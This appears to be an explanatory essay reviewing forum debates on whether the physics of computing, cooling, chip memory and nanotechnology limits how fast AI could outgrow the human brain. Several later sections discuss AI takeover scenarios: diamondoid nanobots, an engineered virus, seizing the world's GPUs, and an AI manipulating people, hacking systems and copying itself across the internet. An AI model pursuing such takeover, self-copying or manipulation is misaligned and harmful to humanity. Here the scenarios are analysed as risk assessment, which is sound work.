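Cannell's point about the shape of computers holds up better. A solid block of circuits produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, unless coolant runs through the block. Chip makers therefore put fast logic in thin, flat layers, and what they stack is mostly memory, which gives off much less heat. But a flat layout limits a chip's connections to outside memory. Making every component D times smaller fits D² times as many transistors on the chip, but only about D times as many wires to that memory.

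### How much heat can a human head lose?

Cannell thought cooling had also shaped human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, and brain tissue produces ten times as much heat per unit of volume as the rest of the body. He suggested that sweating over the whole skin made both this large brain and long-distance running possible. A reader told him about a small scientific literature on whether poor cooling had limited brain size in early primates until some other change removed the limit. The reader was unsure whether the idea was true but knew of no decisive evidence against it.

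A pseudonymous commenter, faul_sname, doubted in the thread under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that heat limits the human brain today, and made three estimates of how much the body can get rid of:

- An athlete can sweat two litres an hour, which removes about a kilowatt if the sweat evaporates.
- A well-trained person can produce about 5 watts of power per kilogram for an hour. For someone weighing 70 kilograms that is 350 watts, and the body must be able to shed at least as much heat.
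- About 45 litres of blood flow through the brain each hour. A brain that used 160 watts would warm this blood by about 3°C, and brains tolerate a range of 3 to 4°C.

The second estimate is too low. Muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into motion, so someone producing 350 watts of mechanical power gives off around a kilowatt of heat. The third estimate is the most relevant to the brain and sets the tightest limit. A brain 3°C warmer than the blood reaching it would be constantly at about 40°C, a high fever. If it could stand only half that warming, the same blood flow would still cool an 80-watt brain, which uses four times the usual 20 watts. The commenter added that wider arteries could bring more blood, and concluded that the brain could probably use ten times as much energy without overheating, but not a hundred times as much.

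CARTA's *Whole Body Cooling Efficiency*, a reference page from a research centre on human origins, confirms that people lose heat mainly by sweating when in hot weather or during hard exercise. It also notes that all apes and Old World monkeys sweat to some extent to cool themselves, so humans differ from them in degree.

The commenter thought space was probably the tightest limit on the human brain, ahead of energy and cooling. Babies are born with soft gaps between the bones of the skull, which leave room for the brain to grow. Leaving the brain less protected is a serious risk, so the extra room must be worth a lot. The commenter ranked energy second, since an animal has to find food to fuel its brain. Wentworth similarly gave the width of the birth canal as an example of a limit an engineer could ignore.

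Bird brains suggest that brain tissue can be denser than ours. A reader asked Cannell about a claim that they do about ten times as much computation for their size. Cannell agreed that bird forebrains have more neurons per unit of volume, but didn't know whether they also have more synapses or just fewer per neuron. He added that larger brains tend to be less dense, because heat production grows with volume and cooling with surface area. The blood-flow estimate makes it doubtful that the need for cooling explains the human brain's density.

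### Refrigerators and cold places

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer seems to need less energy. Adele Lopez, a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, pointed out that ordinary chips can work at around 230 kelvin and that one recent chip works at 0.02 kelvin. Another commenter replied that refrigeration would use all the energy saved.

Erasing a bit in a computer at a low temperature T₁ releases at least kT₁ ln 2 of heat. If the surroundings are at a higher temperature T₂, even a perfect refrigerator needs (T₂/T₁ − 1) joules of work to move each joule of heat out. The total energy per bit is therefore

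kT₁ ln 2 + kT₁ ln 2 × (T₂/T₁ − 1) = kT₂ ln 2.

Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit once the refrigerator is included. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, erasing a bit releases 0.0046 eV and the refrigerator adds 0.0133, for a total of 0.0179 eV, the same as for a computer at room temperature. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan, Landauer's principle comes from the same relation between energy and entropy that stops heat flowing by itself from cold things to hot ones. A refrigerator therefore can't get around it. For this reason, DaemonicSigil defined T as the temperature of the environment in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

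A naturally cold place lowers the limit because heat can leave without a refrigerator. Lopez accepted the correction and suggested Antarctica, where a computer at 230 kelvin could perform about 35% more erasures for the same energy than at the brain's 310 kelvin. Cannell replied that solar panels there would produce very little for much of the year. As he understood it, companies build data centres in Norway and Sweden mainly for the cheap electricity, not the cold.

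Deep space is far colder, at about 3 kelvin, but a machine there can lose heat only by radiation, and cold surfaces radiate very little. A computer that ran at the Landauer limit and used 10 watts at 300 kelvin would need about 0.02 square metres of radiator. At 30 kelvin it would use only 1 watt but need 22 square metres.

Real chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, so refrigeration might still help them. The commenter who corrected Lopez suggested that a cold computer could represent its bits with lower voltages. The voltage a transistor needs to switch off falls roughly in proportion to temperature, and the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Cooling a chip from 300 to 77 kelvin could therefore cut that energy about 15-fold. Running a perfect refrigerator would multiply the reduced energy use by 3.9, so the total would still fall nearly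 fourfold. With a refrigerator a quarter as efficient, the total would fall by only about 20%.

### Speed or memory

The brain's fastest fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and signals on a chip travel at around half the speed of light. Each can therefore cross roughly 10 centimetres in one tick, which lasts a thousandth of a second in the brain and a billionth of a second on the chip. Low voltage doesn't explain why the brain is so slow, because Cannell estimates that transistors running at the brain's 70 millivolts could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons.

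He thinks the reason is power. If each operation already uses close to the least possible energy, a machine that performs a thousand times as many per second needs a thousand times the power. If it is limited to 10 watts, it can work on only a thousandth as much memory. The table uses his figure of about 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 100 terabytes, for the memory in the brain's synapses.

| Clock rate | Power for a whole brain | Memory that 10 watts could keep in use | Water needed for cooling, if it warms by 10°C |
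|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz (brain) | 10 W | 100 terabytes | 0.24 grams a second |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW | 100 gigabytes | 0.24 litres a second |
| 1 GHz (chip) | 10 MW | 100 megabytes | 240 litres a second |

Cannell argues that the large, slow machine is the better choice because anything that learns has to remember what it has learned, and a small, fast machine would waste time relearning what it had forgotten. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, after compression. This matches the capacity of the synapses, which he says is "probably not a coincidence". He also points out that primates, elephants and whales separately evolved very large brains along with lifespans of more than 40 years.

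Limited power is a good explanation of why an animal on 10 watts thinks slowly, but it doesn't show that thinking fast is inefficient. A brain that runs a thousand times faster on a thousand times the power uses the same energy for each thought, so 10 kilowatts could run either one fast brain or a thousand slow ones.

Cooling wouldn't prevent a machine from running at 1 MHz either. At that speed, a brain-sized machine would give off about as much heat per square metre as a 2021 GPU, by Cannell's estimate, and a kitchen tap at full flow could carry the heat away. The machine could also be larger, since an electrical signal can travel 150 metres in one tick (a millionth of a second), although longer wires would use more energy. Cooling would be much harder at 1 GHz, because the machine would give off 10 megawatts and have to fit within about 15 centimetres for signals to cross it in one tick.

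Cannell concluded that even a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could barely outpace an artificial brain if both used similar chips with the same clock rate. Wentworth objected that this wording excludes, by definition, any advantage from faster hardware. Cannell explained that he meant the brain needs very few steps for each thought. A digital mind could still think much faster than a person by taking more steps per second, but it would have to work in a brain-like way to do so.

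### Brain-sized networks on GPUs

GPUs can't apply their full speed to a large network, because they keep its weights in separate memory chips. Cannell estimated that a 2021 GPU could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A brain-sized network would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to hold it, and together they could do 1,000 times the arithmetic needed to run one copy at brain speed. He argued that they could run 1,000 copies at about brain speed, but not one copy 1,000 times faster.

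In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, imagined an AI that was smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann and thought a thousand times faster. Cannell replied that GPUs couldn't provide that speed for a brain-sized network any time soon. He thought the extra speed made little difference to training, since a thousand copies learning in parallel are almost as good as one learning a thousand times faster.

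The obstacle is the time it takes to read the memory. A GPU has to fetch every weight it holds to advance the network by one step. It can use each fetched weight for hundreds of copies of the network, but it can't start the next step until it has gone through all the weights. Cannell wrote in the prize thread that memory capacity limits the size of the model, while arithmetic and bandwidth limit its speed. The number of steps per second is at most the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of memory in use.

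The table uses Nvidia's published specifications to check his claim against newer hardware. It assumes a network of 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes.

| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth per second | GPUs needed to hold the network | Most steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, on sale in 2021 | 80 gigabytes | 2 terabytes | 1,560 | 25 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 288 gigabytes | 8 terabytes | 430 | 28 |
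| Rubin, announced for 2026 | 288 gigabytes | 22 terabytes | 430 | 76 |

Cannell puts the brain's natural rate at about 100 steps a second, so even the newest of these GPUs would run a brain-sized network slightly slower than a brain. A Blackwell Ultra GPU also still has surplus arithmetic capacity. It can read 16 trillion 4-bit weights a second and do enough arithmetic to use each one for over 400 copies of the network. His 2022 claim has held up well for a network that large with every weight in use at every step.

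One of two ways around this limit is to spread the network over more GPUs than it needs, leaving most of their memory empty. With ten times as many GPUs, each holds a tenth of the weights and can read them all in a tenth of the time. Adding GPUs therefore increases speed until they spend most of their time exchanging results, contrary to Cannell's claim that it would give more copies but not more speed.

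The chip maker Cerebras goes further by putting the memory beside the processors, on one chip the size of a dinner plate. Its third-generation chip holds 44 gigabytes and can read all of it more than 400,000 times a second. A brain-sized network would need about 2,800 of these chips, and the links between them would keep it far below that rate. Cannell himself had predicted that machines combining memory and processing would eventually be both brain-sized and fast, and he counts such machines as brain-like.

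The other way is to use a smaller network. Cannell dismissed this in 2022, writing that people want brain-sized networks because "that is what intelligence requires". A year later, he noted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the computation needed to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience could instead train a model a hundred times smaller on far more data.

AI companies have mostly chosen smaller models and more data. Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, 200 times fewer than the brain has synapses. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Stored at 4 bits per weight, the model fits in the memory of two Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which could read the weights fast enough to produce at most about 1,000 tokens a second. Delays elsewhere in the system keep the real speed well below that maximum,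 but one copy of such a model can still produce tokens several times faster than human thought, which Cannell estimates at about 10 tokens a second.

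## Are living cells already the most efficient possible nanomachines?

Chip factories take months or years to turn a new design into hardware, so an AI that relies on them can't get much better computers within days. In Yudkowsky's scenario, strong nanotechnology removes this delay. He imagines molecular machines that build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny robots of diamond-like carbon that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's blood and all strike at once.

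The same technology could build computers. Cannell estimated that a superintelligence with the computing power of ten billion human brains would need 100 terawatts if it ran on GPUs, about five times as much power as humanity uses. A millionfold gain in energy efficiency from nanotechnology would cut that to 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. He said he would be closer to agreeing with Yudkowsky if such a gain were easy to achieve.

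In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell argues that cells are already nanorobots working at the limits of thermodynamics. He wrote that they copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least possible energy, and that energy efficiency is the "dominant constraint" on anything that copies itself. He thinks superintelligences could not improve much on cells "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics".

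Cannell had defended this claim at greater length six months earlier, when Noosphere89 (2022) asked the forum, *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* There he defined strong nanotechnology as artificial cells that do everything living cells do, but orders of magnitude better, above all by copying themselves much faster and with much less energy. He argued that if biology is Pareto-efficient, only weak nanotechnology is possible, which is just bioengineering.

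### The energy of one molecular step

Cannell estimated that one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, provides roughly 1 eV, the same as his figure for a reliable bit, and said that cells typically use one ATP to read or write a bit or two. In a living cell, ATP provides closer to half an electronvolt. DirectedEvolution, a commenter who was a biomedical engineering graduate student, pointed out that this is still almost 30 times the Landauer limit.

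The gap is about the same for the two most important copying steps in a cell. An enzyme that copies DNA adds one of four bases at a time. That choice is worth two bits, so the Landauer minimum is 2 × 0.0185 = 0.037 eV. The cell uses about two ATPs' worth of energy, or 1 eV, which is 28 times the minimum. To make a protein, the cell adds one of twenty amino acids at a time. That choice is worth log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, so the minimum is 0.08 eV. The cell uses about four ATPs' worth, which is 26 times the minimum.

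Cannell answered that DirectedEvolution was probably confusing the limits for reliable and unreliable bits. Bacteria do copy DNA reliably, with about one uncorrected error in ten billion bases. The barrier formula he used for computers, kT ln(1/p), gives 0.6 eV for that error rate at body temperature, so by this standard DNA copying is within a factor of two of the minimum. But a machine doesn't have to lose all the barrier energy as heat, and cells don't rely on one high barrier for accuracy, since their enzymes also check the new strand and cut out wrong bases.

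Cells fall short of the limit in at least one other kind of copying. In *Thermodynamics of computational copying in biochemical systems*, Ouldridge, Govern and ten Wolde (2017) studied how molecules inside a cell record the state of its receptors, the proteins that detect outside signals. They found that a standard network for this copying can't in general reach the minimum energy, however slowly its reactions run. Their result concerns receptors, not DNA, but it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that cells operate at the limit.

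### Why a replicator has to erase information

DirectedEvolution also couldn't see what adding a building block to a molecule had to do with erasing a bit. Cannell answered that a molecular assembler overwrites matter much as a computer overwrites its memory. It turns a jumble of atoms into one particular structure, so the jumble's disorder has to go somewhere else, normally into the surroundings as heat. A reversible assembler could avoid releasing this heat only by keeping a permanent record of the jumble, and the record would grow with every copy it made.

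DirectedEvolution found this very helpful, and it is a good argument. It explains why reversible computing, which might one day save a lot of energy in computers, would do little for a machine whose purpose is to turn disordered material into copies of itself. But it supports only the Landauer minimum of 0.037 eV per DNA base, not the 1 eV that cells use. When another commenter, philh, asked in what sense a bit moves into the environment, Cannell replied that Landauer's principle is about the energy needed to maintain a bit against noise. Cannell was again treating the height of an energy barrier as the heat released by erasing a bit.

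### From one step to a whole bacterium

For a whole cell, Cannell took his figures from the 2012 paper by Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov. They estimate that an *E. coli* bacterium gives off 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself. The heat released per copy is therefore

1.4 × 10⁻¹³ W × 2,400 s = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ J,

enough to erase about 10¹¹ bits at the Landauer limit. Cannell said this was close to the paper's estimate of how much information the cell contains.

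A commenter called Algon looked up that estimate and thought it absurd. It came to about half a terabyte because it assumed that the bacterium has to put every atom in an exact position, when it only has to make another working bacterium. Half a terabyte is 4 × 10¹² bits, and erasing that many would take some 35 times more energy than the cell gives off. Cannell agreed that the estimate was too high, and estimated from the cell's energy that the true figure was between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ bits. But his argument is then circular, because he derives the amount of information from the energy and then uses that amount to show that the energy is near the minimum.

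The result depends on what counts as information the cell has to write. The table assumes that an *E. coli* has about a billion amino acids in its proteins and 4.6 million base pairs in its genome.

| Task | Energy used (eV) | Landauer minimum (eV) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one base to DNA | 1 | 0.037 | 28 |
| Add one amino acid to a protein | 2.1 | 0.08 | 26 |
| Copy the bacterium, counting the choice of every amino acid | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁷ | 26 |
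| Copy the bacterium, counting only its genome | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 12,000 |

DirectedEvolution had something like the last row in mind. A cell holds the same genetic information in its DNA, in many strands of RNA and in its proteins, so a leaner machine might manage with fewer copies and less energy. Cannell thought this as ridiculous as calling a GPU redundant because the same bits sit in its wires and its caches. A replicator has to read its instructions in order to act on them. He added that a replicator with no redundancy already exists, namely a virus, but that it is "hardly interesting". (A virus can be so lean because it uses the machinery of the cell it infects.)

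### England's bound

Jeremy England, a physicist, found a way to set a minimum without counting bits. England (2013), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived the least heat that a self-copying system must give off. As Ball (2012) explains, the cheapest way to turn one bacterium into two depends on how easily the process could run backwards. In its simplest form, the bound is

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ),

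where Q is the heat released per copy and ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, measured in units of k. The rate at which the replicator makes copies is g, and δ is the rate at which copies turn back into raw material. Long-lived copies have a small δ, so a durable replicator has to release more heat than a fragile one.

Gunnar Zarncke cited England's paper in the 2022 thread in support of Cannell, who said that, by its estimate, a bacterium uses only six times the minimum energy. This is the best evidence for Cannell's view because it covers the whole cell, but it isn't a limit on all replicators. The minimum depends on how fast a replicator grows, how durable it is and how ordered its insides are, and a machine built from other materials would have its own values for all of these. Zarncke noted that DNA is already very compact, but that the rest of the cell might be redesigned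 with fewer atoms and bonds. A machine could also start from more complex molecules than the simple ones the estimate assumes.

Because speed enters the formula as a logarithm, a replicator that copies itself a thousand times faster adds only ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the right-hand side. Even if that increase applied separately to every amino acid in a bacterium, the minimum would rise by 6.9 kT per amino acid, and *E. coli* already gives off about 80 kT for each. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't rule out the much faster copying that Cannell listed as a mark of strong nanotechnology. Bacteria are slow for mechanical reasons. A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, adds about 20 amino acids a second and contains more than 7,000, so it needs about six minutes just to make the protein parts of another ribosome.

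### Does a weapon need to be efficient?

With unlimited food, a single *E. coli* doubling every 40 minutes would have descendants that outweighed the Earth in less than four days. Bacteria don't do this because they run out of food and because other organisms eat them or fight them off. A dangerous replicator would have to overcome those obstacles, but it could do so without being more energy-efficient than a bacterium. Invasive species overcome some of them by arriving somewhere that lacks their usual enemies. Immune systems might be unable to recognise a machine made of diamond-like carbon, and enzymes might be unable to digest it.

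The energy is cheap too. By Cannell's figures, a bacterium gives off about a megajoule of heat for every kilogram of dry matter it builds. A machine a hundred times more wasteful would use about 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or a few dollars' worth of electricity. For an AI building computers this way, precision and speed would matter much more than the power bill, and the computers' efficiency would depend on the physics of bits and wires, not on how a bacterium copies itself. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made a similar point about intelligence per watt, remarking that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though an antimatter bomb would be far more efficient.

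Pareto efficiency doesn't help Cannell's argument here. A Pareto-efficient cell can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another, but someone designing a weapon may accept losses on several. A commenter in Noosphere89's thread cited a paper on bacterial shapes, which found that nearly all the species studied have shapes that strike the best available balance between swimming, sensing chemicals and ease of construction. Long rods sense chemicals best but are hard to build. That difficulty matters much less to a company that can grow them in a huge tank than it does in the wild.

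DirectedEvolution similarly argued that people would build nanobots for their own purposes, so the energy a cell needs to copy its DNA tells us little about what nanobots could do for medicine or industry. Cannell replied that only biological goals counted and that human uses were "irrelevant". That reply defends his claim about evolution against the objection, but the claim then doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the machines serve an AI's goals. DirectedEvolution later wrote that cells are certainly not optimal for the purposes of a biotechnology company or a malevolent AI, and Cannell's next comment didn't address this.

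### Where engineers have done better

Byrnes offered photosynthesis as a case where human technology is more efficient than living cells. The best solar cells turn 39% of sunlight into electricity, and splitting water with that electricity stores about 95% of it as chemical energy, so 37% of the sunlight's energy is stored. The best plants store about 4.5%. In full sun, leaves shed up to 80% of the light energy they absorb, because their chemistry can't use it fast enough and the surplus would damage them.

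Cannell objected that Byrnes was measuring harvested plant matter, which is several steps removed from the cell's own energy supply. Plant cells turn up to 28% of sunlight into ATP and a related fuel, and about 9% into sugar. He added, "My standard for efficiency differences is OOM", meaning an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. By that standard, even the eightfold difference in the comparison with whole plants counts as roughly equal efficiency.

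Yudkowsky's replicators would live on air and sunlight. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, whatever the design, so their growth would depend heavily on how much light they could use. If one replicator stores energy eight times as fast as an otherwise identical one, it doubles eight times while the other doubles once, and ends up with 256 descendants to the other's two. But nobody knows how to make a solar cell that copies itself, and Byrnes himself saw little use in comparing plants with human engineering, because they solve different problems.

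Another commenter said that muscles are less efficient than steam engines. This is true of power station turbines, which turn about 40% of their heat into work, compared with about 25% of food energy for muscle. Old piston engines were less efficient than muscle. Turbines also work at temperatures that would destroy a cell, so they are weak evidence about what cell-sized machines could achieve. At that scale, biology has ATP synthase, which is close to perfectly efficient.

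Evolution misses designs it can't reach in small steps. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, mentioned that people get scurvy because our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, and that no animal gets energy from nuclear fusion. Cannell answered that fusion may be impossible in a cell-sized machine, and that neither example concerned how efficiently cells compute. He regards evolution as "mysterious, subtle, and superhuman", and thinks anyone who claims to have found a design flaw in nature is probably wrong. One of his examples is the human retina, which biologists used to call back to front. He now considers it optimal because the layout leaves room inside the eye for the cells that compress the image.

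Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, raised a different objection to strong nanotechnology, based on chemistry, in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that a machine can't just pick up atoms and put them in place. It has to hold and steer the group of atoms around each reaction, which takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes do this in water, and they don't make diamond or steel. Drexler replied that his machines would press reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes. If Smalley was right, nanotechnology would look much like biology, as Cannell expects, but for reasons unrelated to energy.

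### The aside on viruses

Cannell acknowledged in his post that an AI could still kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but he left this out of his main argument because it wasn't part of Yudkowsky's model. He expected people to be very hard to kill this way, and harder every year as ordinary AI improved, mostly because he had a strong prior that biology is extremely efficient. He also thought that even an unaligned AI would have little reason to try, since humans would remain useful to it as "highly efficient general purpose robots".

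A reader who admired much of the post found this part weak. The reader argued that evolution selects viruses for spreading, which often means keeping the host alive, so their efficiency doesn't show what someone could design to kill. The reader also wasn't reassured by the prospect of humans serving as an AI's robots, and saw no reason to assume that an unaligned AI would want to keep an economy going.

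Cannell called the paragraph a tangent that he had included because someone always brings up superviruses when he argues against nanotechnology. He considered biotechnology a likelier weapon for a rogue AI than Drexler's machines, but said a proper analysis would need molecular biology and vaccine research, most of it far from his own background. The commenter he was answering believed that Yudkowsky now expects the rapid self-improvement to come mostly after an AI has killed nearly everyone. The AI then wouldn't need nanotechnology to take over, and could build better hardware afterwards at any pace.

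## Could AI outgrow the brain by using more chips and power?

An animal's skull and food supply limit the size of its brain, but a company can get more computing power by buying more chips. Several of Cannell's readers were willing to accept his claims about the physics and still saw no reason why the physics would constrain AI.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that if chips must use up most of their possible improvement just to match the brain, little room remains for a sudden takeoff afterwards. One reader thought the argument should start with algorithms instead of hardware. In the reader's model, someone first develops an algorithm as capable as the brain's, and can then run it on hardware much less efficient than a brain if they can pay for enough of it.

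### Birds, planes and the price of electricity

Vaniver, another forum member, compared brains with birds. A bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet has a higher top speed and carries more passengers. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* reports that one joule moves 1.4 to 3.0 kilograms of albatross one metre, but only 0.39 to 0.83 kilograms of Boeing 747, which makes the bird roughly two to eight times as efficient.

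Kokotajlo had argued earlier, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient things even where a simple, wasteful design would work nearly as well. He later agreed that his essay didn't really contradict Cannell, but he still saw no reason to care if an AI far smarter and faster than any person used ten thousand times as much energy per computation. He accepted that energy efficiency matters in the sense that "cheese efficiency" does, by which he meant that an AI consuming a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable, even though AI designers don't have to think about cheese.

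Cannell's own cost estimates support Kokotajlo's argument. Cannell thought 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents, which would draw about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per agent. He put power and cooling at $2,000 a year per agent, which is a high estimate, since a kilowatt for a year costs under $900 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting the hardware would bring the total to between $5,000 and $20,000 a year per agent. At the higher price, he thought an agent would have little advantage over low-paid workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. He also expected GPU prices to rise sharply until chip factories could meet the demand. Kokotajlo answered that $2,000 a year is nothing for a machine that can do a person's job, and that a few more years of research would make the machine smarter at the same price.

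Byrnes made the same point with a much more wasteful machine. If a server matched a human brain while using a thousand times as much power, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. (A thousand times 20 watts is 20 kilowatts, or about $2 an hour.)

Cannell largely agreed. He said energy was probably not a "taut constraint" on the first human-level AI, and that GPU production was by far the bigger bottleneck. He thought energy mattered more for robots, and most of all for a superintelligence.

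### The 100-terawatt estimate

Under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a commenter asked why anyone should care about the power budget when humanity already generates so much. Cannell replied with a calculation. Suppose that the best AI design for GPUs takes ten of them, drawing 10 kilowatts, to match one person. Suppose also that a superintelligence able to kill humanity needs the brainpower of ten billion people. It then needs

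10⁴ W × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ W = 100 terawatts

and 100 billion GPUs. Cannell concluded that this was impossible any time soon without nanotechnology.

The arithmetic is right, but by Cannell's figures, an AI that tried to grow this way would run out of chips long before it ran out of power. A hundred terawatts is only about five times humanity's power use, while a hundred billion GPUs is at least 100,000 times the number of high-end GPUs he thought existed.

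An AI that needed 10 kilowatts to replace one American would use about as much power as the country already uses per person. Another commenter calculated that American brains use 6.6 gigawatts in total, while the food system that feeds them uses about 500 gigawatts and the whole country about 3,300. Divided among 330 million people, that is 1.5 kilowatts each for food and 10 kilowatts each for everything.

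### How many brains does a takeover need?

Habryka disputed the other assumption, that a takeover needs the computing power of ten billion brains. He knew of nobody who would now defend it, and thought the figure at least five orders of magnitude too high. He wrote that ten million would probably be enough, and that an AI could do far better than that by avoiding the waste of coordinating people through a global economy. The table applies Cannell's ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts to each of these numbers, and to a lower one from Byrnes.

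| Human-equivalents | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (Cannell) | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 10 million (Habryka, "likely enough") | 100 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 (five orders of magnitude below Cannell) | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |
| 5,000 (Byrnes) | 50,000 | 50 megawatts |

Byrnes first quoted an estimate from *Brain Efficiency* that equated Nvidia's 2021 output with about five million brains. He then cut it to five thousand because Cannell thought memory, not arithmetic, was the main limit. Five thousand brains still seemed like plenty to him, since Hitler and Stalin had each taken control of a noticeable fraction of humanity with one. But they also had millions of followers, so an AI in their position would have to recruit people or replace them.

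When Habryka pressed him, Cannell explained that ten billion was his rough estimate of the intellectual work needed to invent an entirely new way of making much better computers. He thought this would take about as much work as has gone into today's chip industry. He added that taking over the world "would probably require less".

The 100-terawatt figure therefore depends on how quickly the AI must finish. Suppose the chip industry took two million people forty years to build, or 80 million person-years. Ten billion human-equivalents could repeat that work in three days, ten million would need eight years, and 100,000 would need eight centuries. The calculation is a fair reply to someone who expects an AI to reinvent chip-making within a week, but it does not rule out an AI that takes over first, using ordinary hardware, and improves its computers later.

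The illustration may also overstate the work. As another commenter pointed out, a large fraction of human brains are stacking shelves, driving cars or relaxing, and at some jobs no number of average people can replace an expert. Habryka thought modern economies were very inefficient at long-term planning. Cannell called that a deeper disagreement and didn't pursue it.

A reader named Yonadav found the energy limit more informative than Habryka did. Yonadav had imagined that a foom would go far beyond the combined intelligence of humanity, but now thought energy might stop it at around a billion human-equivalents with much better coordination. A project that needed that much electricity would also be hard to hide from energy regulators. Kokotajlo replied that the point of no return would come long before AI reached a billion human-equivalents. He also thought "better coordination" understated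 the difference, since SpaceX's staff consume about as many calories as an equal number of high-school students but differ from them in much more than coordination.

Habryka's phrase "a brain the size of a factory" could mean many copies of one AI or a single gigantic one, which would be much harder to build. A commenter assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Under the usual scaling rule, a network 10,000 times larger also needs 10,000 times as much data, so training it would take 10³⁶ operations, far more than all the computing humanity has ever done. The commenter expected AIs that need less computing to make human labour obsolete well before then. A factory full of copies avoids the problem because its owner has to train the network only once.

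Another reader doubted that an AI would need much intelligence. It might be enough for it to be willing to do damage, clever enough to manipulate people and hack their systems, and able to copy itself across the internet. Catching and punishing terrorists works partly because they have only one body and care what happens to it, while an AI might not mind losing some of its copies.

### What the follow-up post claimed

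In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell stated his target more exactly. He defines foom as a rise from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilisation, within days or hours. He measures intelligence, I, by how much an agent's possible actions now tell you about the future states of the world (their mutual information, in the language of information theory). An agent gets a high score only by predicting consequences well, which takes computation. Writing "flop" for one arithmetic operation and J for joules, he gives the limit as

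I = min(I/flop × flop/J × J, I/flop × flop/$ × $).

The first term is the limit set by energy and the second is the limit set by money, and the smaller of the two determines the outcome. I/flop measures the quality of the software, while flop/J and flop/$ measure how much computation the hardware delivers per joule and per dollar. A foom requires some combination of these quantities to rise by many orders of magnitude almost at once.

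He leaves better software for a separate argument and asks what hardware alone could do. Since new chips take months or years to arrive, a fast-rising AI would have to seize GPUs that already exist. He assumed a world total of a million high-end ones, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ operations a day.

He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each level above human takes ten times as many as the one before. At the high estimate, training the first superhuman level would occupy every GPU in the world for about 12 days. At the low estimate, he thought an AI might climb three levels in a week, but by his own numbers it would climb two in about 30 hours and reach the third after 13 days.

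Even this assumes the AI can get the GPUs. Cannell runs one of the larger GPU rental markets and guessed that only about a tenth of the world's supply was available to rent. Renting all the flagship chips would cost over a million dollars an hour. The AI would also need a far better design than its rivals had, and a way to train efficiently on machines around the world. Without efficient training of that kind, he estimated, the usable computing power would be ten to a hundred times smaller. He said he would take foom more seriously if human-level training turned out to be cheap, if decentralised training improved a lot, if many more GPUs came up for rent, or if Moore's law sped up.

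Cannell softened *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* after publishing it. In the original text, preserved in an audio version, he goes straight from calling the probability of these scenarios small to an analogy with the Manhattan Project. He later added that sudden fooms, though hypothetical, seem the most obviously dangerous scenarios, because humanity might get only one try and couldn't learn from its failures.

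The narrowest version of Cannell's claim appeared in the comments on the first post, where a reader summarised it after a long exchange. In this version, people could train an AI somewhat smarter than themselves, but it could not suddenly become a million times more capable on its training hardware and then strike with nanotechnology before the training run ended. Cannell largely agreed, adding that he expected AI to learn continuously, so the run would never really end. The reader concluded that anyone who predicts a sudden improvement of more than a hundredfold on the same hardware has to answer Cannell's objections first.

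That is a reasonable demand, but doom remains quite possible even so. Wentworth argued that one loophole would be enough, and that better hardware designed by the AI could be one. He also thought Cannell's main claim sounded like a cap on superhuman intelligence. Cannell denied ever believing in such a cap, and said it was obvious that AIs would become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on far more power.

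Habryka listed other routes, including more GPUs, optical connections between chips, reversible computing and lab-grown brain tissue. Cannell answered that these would take time and that their gains would not multiply. Habryka complained that Cannell kept switching between what current technology allows and what future technology might. Cannell said he did so because readers kept applying his near-term arguments to the distant future, or the reverse.

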